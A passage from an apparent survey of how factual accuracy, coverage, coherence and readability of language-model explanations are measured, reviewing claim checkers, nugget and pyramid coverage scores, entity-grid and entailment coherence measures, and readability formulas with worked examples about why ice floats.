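| FAITH | Gains on two of four sets of questions | The average gain: 0.3 points (published: 1.2); refusal of questions it can't answer |

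KnowRL training raised the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, but this overstates the gain because the score excludes questions the model declines. Before training, the model answered about 449 of 500 questions and got nine right. Afterwards, it answered only 35 and got two right.

Some of the failures may be due to how Amatya and colleagues reproduced the methods. They ran only about a tenth of FactGRPO's training steps and retrained FactAlign without one part of its data. FactAlign's developers had also found no gain without that part.

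When all five methods started from the same model, none clearly improved on it. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after the relevance filter was applied. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its training had cut their average length from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and VeriScore gives such answers zero precision. Excluding them raised its precision from 10 to 78 percent. The experiment used one small model and limited training, so larger models might benefit more. But at this scale, the choice of evidence, K and relevance filter changed the scores more than the training did.

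### Checking whole sentences

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole to avoid the errors that come from splitting it. The system lists the pairs of things that the sentence links, including causes and their effects, and joins these pairs into a graph. If the graph is in one piece and no two things are more than three links apart, a language model checks the sentence directly. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, writes new claims for the uncertain parts and searches again.

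ElementCheck was tested on 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses and on two sets of scientific answers. The overall score multiplies coverage, here the share of sentences that receive a verdict, by balanced accuracy on those sentences. With the model Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck scored 65.9 and VeriScore 54.1, partly because ElementCheck reached a verdict on more sentences.

A fairer comparison used GPT-4o-mini and 2,468 sentences for which ElementCheck, VeriScore and another method had all produced verdicts. With three labels (supported, refuted, and not enough evidence), ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57.1 percent and VeriScore 51.8 percent. With two labels, they were nearly equal, at 73.8 and 74.4 percent. ElementCheck is therefore better at separating false claims from unproven ones, but not at finding unsupported sentences in general.

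Searching again with more specific claims contributed most of the gain. In a version without the graph, a single search round caught only 16 percent of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of search results lowered that share to 11 percent, but a second, targeted search raised it to 52 percent. The graph limited the second search to complicated sentences, which reduced its use from 59 to 21 percent of sentences without lowering balanced accuracy.

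Checking whole sentences makes the score coarser. Two of M's four sentences contain an error, so its precision would be 50 percent.

### Reusing evidence

EAVer is designed to check claims with fewer searches. Related claims often need the same evidence, but older methods search for each one separately. Zheng and colleagues trained a language model to group claims about the same thing, estimate its confidence in each group, and search only for groups that contain an uncertain claim. The model then writes a short note on the evidence, which it can use for other claims. For M, one search on the density of water might cover both the 9 percent expansion and the temperature at which water is densest.

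The version based on Qwen3-8B made about 3 searches per response, compared with 16 for the older method that searched least and 107 for SAFE. It was also more accurate than the best older method that used searches. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, was 73.4 on one benchmark (2.9 points higher) and 74.1 on another (4.7 points higher). The second result is stronger evidence because people labelled that benchmark, while VeriScore had labelled the data behind the first.

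Even so, EAVer accepted 42 percent of the unsupported claims on the first benchmark and 36 percent on the second, while VeriScore accepted 55 and 50 percent. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, by contrast, almost everything VeriScore accepted was supported. The texts and the underlying models differed, but the standard of comparison probably matters too. The audit's annotators saw only the retrieved evidence, so they could not have noticed when a search returned misleading pages.

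EAVer's confidence did not reliably indicate whether its verdicts were right. On the first benchmark, it was right on 85 percent of high-confidence claims, 67 percent of medium-confidence claims and 80 percent of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar-sounding claims lead to vague searches. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a search for the claim that he won the 1922 prize finds pages with both years. High-confidence claims have a different problem, because if the model shares a common misconception, it won't search for evidence against it.

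### Reading whole documents

Checking a specialist explanation takes more than the few lines a search engine shows for each result. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied research reports written by language models. Its checker reads the whole report to understand a claim, searches widely, summarises the documents it finds and then looks in each one for answers to detailed questions. If the evidence is insufficient, it starts another round.

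The new checker judged 83.4 percent of 621 test claims correctly, compared with 55.9 percent for SAFE and 52.5 percent for VeriScore. All three checkers used GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. About 59 percent of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate than using SAFE or VeriScore. Both rejected most of the supported claims, often because their searches hadn't found the evidence. Using GPT-5 raised the new checker's accuracy to 87.2 percent.

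Checking one claim with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16. At that price, checking an explanation with six claims would cost about $7. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3 percent.

The labels were hard to produce. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral-level specialists to judge claims in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among them. The researchers had inserted an error into about four in five of the test claims. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly, so they must have accepted many of the errors. They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three successively stronger checkers, and changed their own labels when the checker's evidence was better. After three rounds, their accuracy was 90.9 percent.

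Two of these three checkers were versions of the one that Huang and colleagues later evaluated. The specialists therefore saw its arguments when they revised the labels, which may have favoured it in the final comparison. On two older benchmarks, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6 and 82.0 percent of the time. This bias is less likely to affect those results, although Huang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels.

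### Checking without outside evidence

Some methods check the model that wrote the answer for signs of error instead of searching for evidence. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. The idea, as *HalluScan* (2026) explains, is that claims a model makes up vary from one answer to the next, while facts it has learned stay the same.

Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. A program collects several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "4 °C" and "four degrees Celsius" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

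semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose we ask a model ten times at what temperature water is densest. If six answers are 4 °C and four are 0 °C, the entropy is 0.67, which indicates a possible error. If all ten are 0 °C, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The method measures how much the answers vary, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

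*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious this limitation is by asking Llama, Qwen and Mistral models general-knowledge and science questions. It called an error "self-consistent" if the model's main answer and 15 further answers all meant the same wrong thing. Larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

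Each detection method's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied when the model was asked the same question repeatedly, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeated the same wrong answer.

Internal probes did better. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect errors from the numbers a language model computes while processing an answer. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.69 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. They did worse on self-consistent errors when the training questions came from a different dataset. They also need access to the model's internal workings, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

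A second model can catch some errors the first one misses. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model that read the same answer, scores on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This works if the two models make different mistakes. A larger Llama model repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to semantic entropy by pooling several models' answers.

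In the study of Colombian law described earlier, however, models that chose a wrong option usually chose the same one. Multiple-choice questions allow fewer wrong answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

These experiments used short answers, and scientific text is harder. For *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) wrote 900 questions in nine languages about award-winning papers on language technology. They labelled more than 7,000 answers from 16 models for fluency and, separately, for factuality, then tested six tools for detecting answers that are fluent but false. The tools did not include semantic entropy or probes.

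All six tools did poorly, with a macro-F1 below 0.46. SelfCheckGPT scored highest, at 0.459, and was the only one that used no outside evidence. It checks whether several answers from a language model agree with each other. When Sinha and colleagues left out the answers with language errors, its score rose to 0.530, so poor fluency in some languages accounts for only part of the difficulty. They ran the tool with Gemma 2, which had written few of the answers, so the result provides little evidence of how well the tool would have worked if each model had checked its own answers.

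The other five tools did check the answers against the papers, but one section at a time, and they kept the highest probability of an error from any section. An answer that one section supported could therefore still fail because of a section on a different subject. For English answers, giving the tools only the relevant section clearly improved one tool but made another slightly worse.

The rate of hallucinations varied with the type of question, but not measurably with how often a paper had been cited. Hallucinations occurred in 76 percent of cases where the question was about a quantity and 35 percent of those where it was about whether something was true. They also occurred in 8 of the 17 cases where the question was about causes, but 17 cases are too few to show whether explanations are more or less at risk.

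## How is coverage measured?

To measure coverage, someone must first decide what the explanation should contain, because checking each claim in the text can reveal false statements but not missing ones. Much of the disagreement about coverage scores comes from this decision.

### Weighting points by how many writers include them

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the pyramid method in 2004 to evaluate summaries. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes how annotators compare several people's summaries of the same material and look for information that recurs, even in different words. Each piece of information is a content unit, weighted by the number of summaries that contain it. In the paper's example, six people summarised a case of industrial espionage. All six wrote that a manager named Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit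 has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. Typically, a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the method its name.

Suppose four people explain why ice floats, and their explanations contain these units:

| Content unit | Weight | In text M? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice is less dense than liquid water | 4 | Yes |
| Its molecules form an open lattice | 3 | Yes |
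| Hydrogen bonds hold the lattice together | 3 | No |
| The same mass takes up about 9 percent more volume | 3 | Yes |
| A body floats if it weighs less than the water it would displace | 2 | No |
| Water is densest at about 4 °C | 1 | No |

The units in M have a total weight of 10. The score divides this by the highest total a text could reach with a given number of units. The method has two versions, which set that number differently. The "modified" score uses the average number of units per human text, which is four here. The four heaviest units add up to 13, so M scores 10/13, or 0.77. The original score uses the number of units in the text itself. M makes five different statements, and the five heaviest units add up to 15, so it scores 10/15, or 0.67.

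The original score resembles precision. An answer that stated only that ice is less dense than water would get a perfect original score of 4/4 but a modified score of 4/13, or 0.31. In a 2005 evaluation of summarisation systems, Nenkova and colleagues found that the modified score distinguished better between systems and agreed better with other human judgments.

The pyramid allows good explanations to differ, since M's score would stay the same if one unit of weight 3 were swapped for another. But it assumes all the writers are equally capable. If three of the four had confused covalent with hydrogen bonds, the mistake would have a weight of 3, and repeating it would raise M's score.

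### Lists of essential points

The pyramid method needs several human texts for every question. In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopted a simpler method that needs only a list of facts, called "nuggets". An assessor compiles the list from the relevant documents, choosing facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, and labels each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential.

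Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a large collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. GPT-4o read the relevant documents, built up a list of at most 30 nuggets, labelled them and kept the top 20. It then marked each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The main score is:

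coverage = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. In a sample of five nuggets from GPT-4o's list, four were vital. One answer fully supported two of those four, for a score of 0.50. In a sample from a list that a human assessor had edited, only one nugget was vital. The same answer supported it and would have scored 1.

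The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 when people had edited the model's lists and 0.73 when they had written their own. For individual questions, it averaged only 0.36 to 0.54. The method can therefore help compare two models' average coverage, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is complete. Agreement on individual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when people edited the list and the model only did the matching. Editing a list took about an hour per question, and writing one from scratch took two and a half hours.

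Models also differ in how strictly they match. In 2024, GPT-4o marked 27 percent of the nuggets on the human-edited lists as fully supported, while the assessors marked 36 percent. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for the next year, when GPT-4.1 scored all 20 hand-judged systems 0.03 to 0.16 higher than the assessors did. The best of these systems scored 0.39 by hand and 0.48 automatically, so by either measure it left out or only partly stated more than half of the vital points.

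The 2025 track also divided each question into subtopics and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of its nuggets. The same system scored 0.70 on this looser measure.

The list for text M has the four key points taken from H. M states three of them correctly but gets the one about hydrogen bonds wrong, so its coverage is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Its other error, that water is densest at 0 °C, doesn't affect the score because none of the four points is about temperature.

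A list of questions can replace the list of points. The checker then has to compare each answer with the right one, because M's answer about what holds the lattice together is wrong. A checker that only looked for an answer to each question would still give M 4 out of 4.

### Contradicted and absent points

M would also have scored 0.75 if it had said nothing about bonds. TREC's "not supported" label applies to both cases.

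*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) scores coverage and contradictions separately. Physicians answered 201 questions that patients had asked on a medical platform. Other physicians divided the answers into 1,589 statements and classed 892 of them as "must have". Coverage is the share of must-have statements that a model's answer entails. A second score counts the statements, must-have or not, that the model's answer contradicts. GPT-4 judged whether an answer entailed or contradicted each statement. On a sample of 402 statements, it agreed with the majority of three physicians 83 percent of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other.

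In one case, the physicians wrote that combining the drugs Buspar and Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome. According to the model's answer, the two had no known major interactions. An answer that never mentioned interactions would also have failed to warn the patient, but it would not have falsely reassured them. This is a good reason to treat a contradiction as worse than an omission. However, counting contradictions is not enough to measure coverage, because an empty answer contradicts nothing and would get a perfect score.

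Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, combine the two. If C is the share of required points that the answer states and K the share that it contradicts, then:

correctness = 2C(1 − K) / (C + 1 − K)

M states three of the four points and contradicts one, so it scores 0.75. If it had omitted the point about bonds instead of contradicting it, K would be 0 and the score would rise to 0.86. The formula doesn't penalize contradictions when C = 0, because every such answer scores 0. An answer that contradicted three points and omitted the fourth would therefore score the same as an empty one.

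*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds "avoid" nuggets to the list, for wrong or off-topic content that should lower the score. A teacher who knew that pupils often think water is densest at 0 °C could list that statement as an avoid nugget, and M would lose points for it. This only works for errors that someone has foreseen.

How much more to penalize a contradiction than an omission depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. A single score doesn't show how the two were weighted, so it is safer to report stated, contradicted and absent points separately.

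### Three automatic measures compared

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) tests three automatic ways to find information missing from an answer. All three calculate what share of the relevant facts in a set of background texts the answer covers.

- *Entailment-based.* A language model splits the answer and the background texts into atomic claims, discards irrelevant ones from the background texts, and tests which claims entail which others. A background claim counts as covered if a claim in the answer entails it.
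- *Question-based.* As with QAGS, the model puts the same questions to the background texts and to the answer under test, and compares the results.
- *End-to-end.* The model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

The entailment-based measure needs the most work. For an answer with 6 claims and background texts with 30, it takes 1,230 comparisons.

The researchers ran each measure with five openly available language models on two collections in which the background texts contradict one another. They knew which texts each test answer reflected, so they could check whether its score was plausible. The entailment-based measure did worst with every model, probably because it compares single claims without their context. The best end-to-end version gave plausible scores 85 percent of the time on average, and the best question-based version 81 percent. The question-based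 measure depended much less on which model ran it. On long texts, the end-to-end measure sometimes failed to match facts that were worded differently in the answer.

A plausible score can still rest on a wrong list of missing facts, so Dejl and colleagues also checked the lists by hand for 50 samples from one of the collections. The best version of the entailment-based measure made no mistakes in 48 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for the question-based measure and 88 percent for the end-to-end measure. This favours the end-to-end measure, which is the simplest, but the sample is small and comes from the collection on which that measure did better. On the other collection, the question-based measure did better with three of the five models.

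Both collections also have an unusual definition of a complete answer, which must report all sides of a conflict. If one background text wrongly said that covalent bonds hold ice together, an explanation that left this out would lose coverage. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not account for how reliable the background texts are.

They then scored five models' answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The same models came first and last for coverage on both of the better measures, but the top model scored 0.71 on one and 0.83 on the other, so coverage scores from different measures can't be compared directly.

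### When the most important claim is wrong

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether scores that weight every claim equally, such as FActScore, fall when an answer omits the main point or gets it wrong. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions with a paragraph each, then make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information made false. If the question was how many planets the solar system has, the first copy might list the planets without giving the number, and the second might say there are nine.

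The VITAL scores use only the claims or nuggets that GPT-4o labels vital. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports, and vital coverage is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains.

| Questions | Score (%) | Unaltered | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a single answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
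| | Vital coverage | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| | Vital coverage | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7 percent when the key information was wrong, and it did not fall when that information was missing. For questions with a single answer, vital precision fell by a third when the key information was wrong, and vital coverage fell by almost half when it was missing.

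For open-ended questions, vital precision was hardly more sensitive than FActScore, mostly because the answers contained more vital claims. They had about 11, so one false vital claim lowers the score by about 9 points. Answers to the other questions had about four, so one false vital claim lowers it by about 23 points. Explanations are probably more like the answers to open-ended questions, some of which came from Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as biology and economics. Weighting vital claims more heavily is therefore likely to help less with explanations than the figures for single-answer questions suggest.

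Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 90 percent of the falsified single-answer responses, but also 45 percent of the unaltered ones. GPT-4o wrote the unaltered answers, so some may contain real errors, but so many were flagged that a single flag is weak evidence of an error.

### Covering more and getting more wrong

A writer can raise precision by saying less and coverage by saying more. The table shows this with the four key points about ice. The long answer, which is invented, makes 20 claims, 12 of them true, and includes all four points. The last column is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Coverage here counts only the key points, unlike recall in F1@K.

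| Answer | True claims | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice is less dense than water" | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Text M | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Long answer | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Text H | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Combining the two scores stops the one-sentence answer from ranking first, but the long answer still scores higher than M, even though it contains eight false claims and M contains two. Anyone who cares how many errors a reader sees has to report that number too.

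TREC has limited answer length in several ways. Its early question-answering scores included a penalty for long answers, which Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) describe as a surrogate for precision. Such a penalty is easy to compute, but it lowers the score equally for true and false sentences of the same length. The 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation capped answers at 400 words. The RAGTIME track used the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and how well cited sources support each sentence (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

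The medical answers in *K-QA* show that the trade-off is not strict. Adding three example answers to the prompt increased the average length of GPT-4's answers from 63 to 133 words. Coverage rose from 57.5 to 67.7 percent, while contradictions rose only from 24 to 25 per 100 answers. With the same examples, GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers, covered more and contradicted the physicians less often. Google's Bard averaged 242 words but covered 62.5 percent, less than GPT-4 did with the examples. However, Manes and colleagues counted only contradictions of statements on the physicians' list, so longer answers may have contained other false claims that neither score counted.

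### Whose points count

Experts who know a subject equally well may choose different points. Nenkova and colleagues cite evidence that even the same person, asked twice to pick sentences for a summary, may pick different ones. Scoring coverage against one expert's list therefore partly measures how closely a writer's priorities match that expert's.

The division into vital and okay nuggets makes this worse, because a small change in one person's judgment can change a score completely. In TREC's tests from 2003 to 2005, 51 of 189 questions had only one or two vital nuggets. With one vital nugget, an answer scores either 0 or 1 on coverage. *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?* reports that the median score across all systems was zero for many questions. It proposes asking several assessors and, as in the pyramid approach, weighting nuggets by agreement, so that a nugget counts for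 more when more assessors call it vital. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* examined the first large-scale use of this method, in 2006, and found that it made scores more stable and better at separating systems, with little extra work.

Even stable weights depend on who the assessors are. For example, five physicists might all call displacement vital to explaining why ice floats, while five chemists might all choose hydrogen bonds. *K-QA*'s physicians decided which statements were essential by discussion, which produced a single list but no record of how much they disagreed at first.

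GPT-4o labelled 66 to 70 percent of its nuggets vital, while human assessors labelled about 60 percent of theirs on the same questions. A model's draft may also influence the people who edit it. Pradeep and colleagues suggest this as one reason why automatic scores agreed better with edited lists than with lists people had written themselves, although the comparison with human-written lists also used fewer questions.

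The choice of key points matters most when a human-written text is compared with a model's. H gets full coverage because the four key points came from H, so its lead over M is partly a result of how the list was made. If a physicist added displacement as a fifth point, H would cover four of five and M three of five. A model's explanation that included displacement but left out the 9 percent figure would score below H on the four-point list but tie with it on the five-point list.

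## How are coherence and readability measured, and what do they leave out?

An explanation can contain every necessary point and still be hard to follow. Jolly and colleagues give the example of an explanation for a fact-check about face masks, which a program assembled from sentences in a journalist's report. It began with 600,000 masks that lacked European certificates, and only then mentioned that the European Union had started sending masks out. A second program swapped the two sentences, which made the text easier to follow. Measures of coherence are meant to detect such faults, while measures of readability estimate how hard the words and sentences are for a reader.

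### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, start from the observation that a coherent text tends to keep returning to the same things. Their method, the entity grid, works in five steps:

1. A program lists the things a text mentions and finds the role of each in every sentence: subject (S), object (O), some other role (X) or absent (–). If a thing has two roles in one sentence, the program keeps the higher one, in the order S, O, X.
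2. It enters the roles in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each thing.
3. It reads down each column and counts the transitions between neighbouring sentences, such as S to S or X to –. With four possible entries, there are 4² = 16 kinds of transition.
4. It divides each count by the total, so that 16 shares describe the text.
5. A ranking model learns which shares are typical of the more coherent of two texts, for example an article and the same article with its sentences shuffled.

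This is the grid for six of the things in text M, the model-generated explanation of why ice floats:

| Sentence | Ice | Water | Molecules | Lattice | Bonds | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | X | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | S | X | X | – |
| 3 | – | S | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | S | X | – | – | – | O |

Six columns and three pairs of neighbouring sentences give 18 transitions. Only one is from S to S (water, between sentences 2 and 3), a share of 0.06. Six are from absent to absent, a share of 0.33.

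M's grid would be the same if M correctly named hydrogen bonds, because the column for bonds records only their role in the sentence. The grid also ignores the words that link causes to effects. "Ice floats although it is less dense than liquid water" has the same entries as M's first sentence, but makes no sense as an explanation. Later researchers have therefore modelled discourse relations, the ways parts of a text connect, such as cause or contrast. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) combines these relations with entities.

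The grid matches human judgments better on some texts than on others. In results reported by Feng and Hirst (2012), Barzilay and Lapata's model picked the more coherent of two summaries in 71 to 81 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) tested it on everyday texts, such as emails and online reviews, that experts had rated for coherence, and it often barely beat the baseline. The grids for these texts were mostly empty, so they contained few informative transitions. Grids for short explanations are likely to have the same problem.

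The same study found that a neural model that did not use the order of the sentences did relatively well. Researchers had often tested coherence models on recognising a text's original order. That task therefore differs from judging how coherent people find the text.

### Coherence as entailment

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, define coherence through entailment. Their definitions apply to an explanation with sentences e₁ to eₙ and the claim C that it explains:

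- *Strong global coherence*: every sentence eᵢ entails C.
- *Weak global coherence*: no sentence eᵢ contradicts C.
- *Local coherence*: no two sentences eᵢ and eⱼ contradict each other.

For the claim "Ice floats on water", text M has local coherence and weak global coherence, despite its two errors. It lacks strong global coherence because its second and third sentences don't imply that ice floats. The human-written text H also lacks it, because its sentence about the lattice doesn't by itself imply that ice floats. Most good explanations contain intermediate steps like this one, so strong global coherence is a poor standard for them.

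Kotonya and Toni count contradictions between a false claim and its explanation as neutral, because the explanation has to contradict the claim. Explanations of false claims can therefore hardly fail the weak test, and they could pass the strong test only by supporting the claim.

Kotonya and Toni had five people judge explanations of 25 health claims and ran three entailment models on the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of explanations that met each definition.

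| Explanations by | Judged by | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | People | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| | Entailment models | 1.3–8.7 | 75.9–87.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
| Model trained on other fact-checks | People | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| | Entailment models | 0.5–8.3 | 76.4–89.5 | 48.0–51.3 |
| Model trained on health claims | People | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| | Entailment models | 0.6–7.6 | 76.2–89.7 | 60.1–64.6 |

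They conclude that entailment models approximate human judgments well for weak global and local coherence, but poorly for strong global coherence. *RU22Fact* (2024), a study of fact-checking on the war between Russia and Ukraine, repeats this conclusion. The poor match on strong global coherence may be due partly to the questionnaire, which asked people how relevant the explanation was to the claim, a looser standard than entailment.

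Even on the other two definitions, the agreement is weaker than the similar percentages make it seem. People found local coherence most often in the journalists' explanations, while all three entailment models found it most often in those from the model trained on health claims. The human ratings are also an uncertain standard. For one of the two models, agreement between raters was between 0.06 and 0.17 on a version of kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kotonya and Toni say that a larger human study is needed.

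*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the three measures with a newer entailment model and applied them to explanations from larger language models. Strong global coherence ranked two of these models in the opposite order from human raters. Llama-70B's explanations met it in 30 percent of cases when the prompt included examples, and GPT-4's met it in 1 percent without examples. Human raters found that 77 percent of GPT-4's explanations made the right verdict clear, left out nothing important and added nothing from outside the source, compared with 33 percent of Llama's.

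For example, one claim was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert programme, which publicises child abductions, because of a government shutdown. Llama's whole explanation was one sentence saying that the programme was not shut down. A one-sentence explanation has no other sentence to contradict, and if a claim is true, restating it also entails it. The shortest way to satisfy all three definitions is therefore to repeat the claim without explaining it. Across all the explanations, the automatic scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of quality.

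### Marking where a reader gets lost

Another approach is to identify sentences that would confuse a reader. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to summarise 100 recently published books that were too long for it to read at once. They used two methods, either summarising sections and merging the results or repeatedly updating a single running summary. Four experienced proofreaders marked every confusing passage in the summaries and wrote down the question it raised. The researchers derived eight types of error from these 1,193 marks.

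| Error type | What confuses the reader | Errors per 100 sentences, running summary | Errors per 100 sentences, merged summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Someone or something appears without enough context | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason is missing or unclear | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The text jumps in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
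| Duplication | Similar information appears again | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the text contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Grammar, spelling or wording is faulty or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Causal omissions matter most for explanations, because explanations are meant to give reasons. Duplication and salience overlap with redundancy, so a low coherence score of this kind may partly reflect repetition.

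To automate the procedure, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the error types and 42 annotated example sentences. GPT-4 then read the whole summary and judged one sentence at a time, either reporting no confusion or writing a question and naming the error type. The score is:

BooookScore = sentences without an error / all sentences

In text M, the last sentence repeats the first, so M would probably score 3/4, or 0.75. A strict reader might also find the third sentence irrelevant, because it gives the temperature at which water is densest and the answer never uses it. That would lower the score to 0.50, and correcting the temperature from 0 °C to 4 °C would not raise it.

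When Chang and colleagues asked the proofreaders to check marks on summaries they had not annotated, the proofreaders confirmed 79.7 percent of each other's marks and 78.2 percent of GPT-4's. Human marks gave the two kinds of summary average scores of 82.1 and 89.4 percent, and GPT-4's marks gave similar averages of 82.4 and 90.8 percent. GPT-4's marks were therefore about as justified as the proofreaders', but the figures don't measure how many errors both missed. GPT-4 marked more omissions than people did, and fewer duplications and language errors.

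Readers sometimes prefer a less coherent summary. In a direct comparison, the proofreaders preferred the merged summaries for structure in 59 percent of cases and the running summaries in 35 percent, but they preferred the running summaries for level of detail in 83 percent. Overall, they favored the merged summaries by only 54 to 44 percent, because some readers accepted a less orderly text in exchange for more detail.

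### The Flesch formula

Most readability formulas use features that a program can count. Rudolf Flesch's reading ease formula, from 1948, uses the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. A score of 50 corresponds roughly to the last year of American high school. Text H has 30 words, 2 sentences and 43 syllables, so its score is:

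206.835 − 1.015 × 15 − 84.6 × 1.433 ≈ 70

If we replace "hydrogen" with "covalent", H becomes false, but its score stays the same because both words have three syllables. Reversing the word order in each sentence wouldn't change the score either.

Text M scores about 63 if "0 °C" is read as "zero degrees Celsius". Correcting the temperature to 4 °C raises the score to about 65, but only because "four" is one syllable shorter than "zero".

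The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the same two quantities to estimate the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

For H, this formula gives about 7, the grade of a pupil aged 12 or 13. Other formulas count letters instead of syllables, or count words that are not on a list of familiar words.

Writers and programs can improve readability scores without making a text clearer. For example, Jolly and colleagues' editing program favours shorter texts on the assumption that they are easier to read. If a formula counts sentence length, a better score may show only that the program shortened the sentences.

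### How formulas and language models compare with readers

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared scores from eight readability formulas and five language models with people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how easy 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers were to read. The table shows how strongly each formula's or model's scores correlated with the summaries' average ratings.

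| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.16 |
| Flesch reading ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall score | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |

The other three language models scored between 0.52 and 0.54, and the other four formulas between −0.06 and 0.21. Flesch-Kincaid, the most common formula in research on plain-language summaries, was among the worst. Relative to word length, it gives sentence length almost three times as much weight as Flesch reading ease does, which suggests that sentence length was less useful than word length here.

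One summary in the collection described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 and the language models rated it 4 or 4.5, but six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above. The long name of the disease makes the text score as harder to read, and the formulas don't account for the explanation that follows it, "a very serious lung disease".

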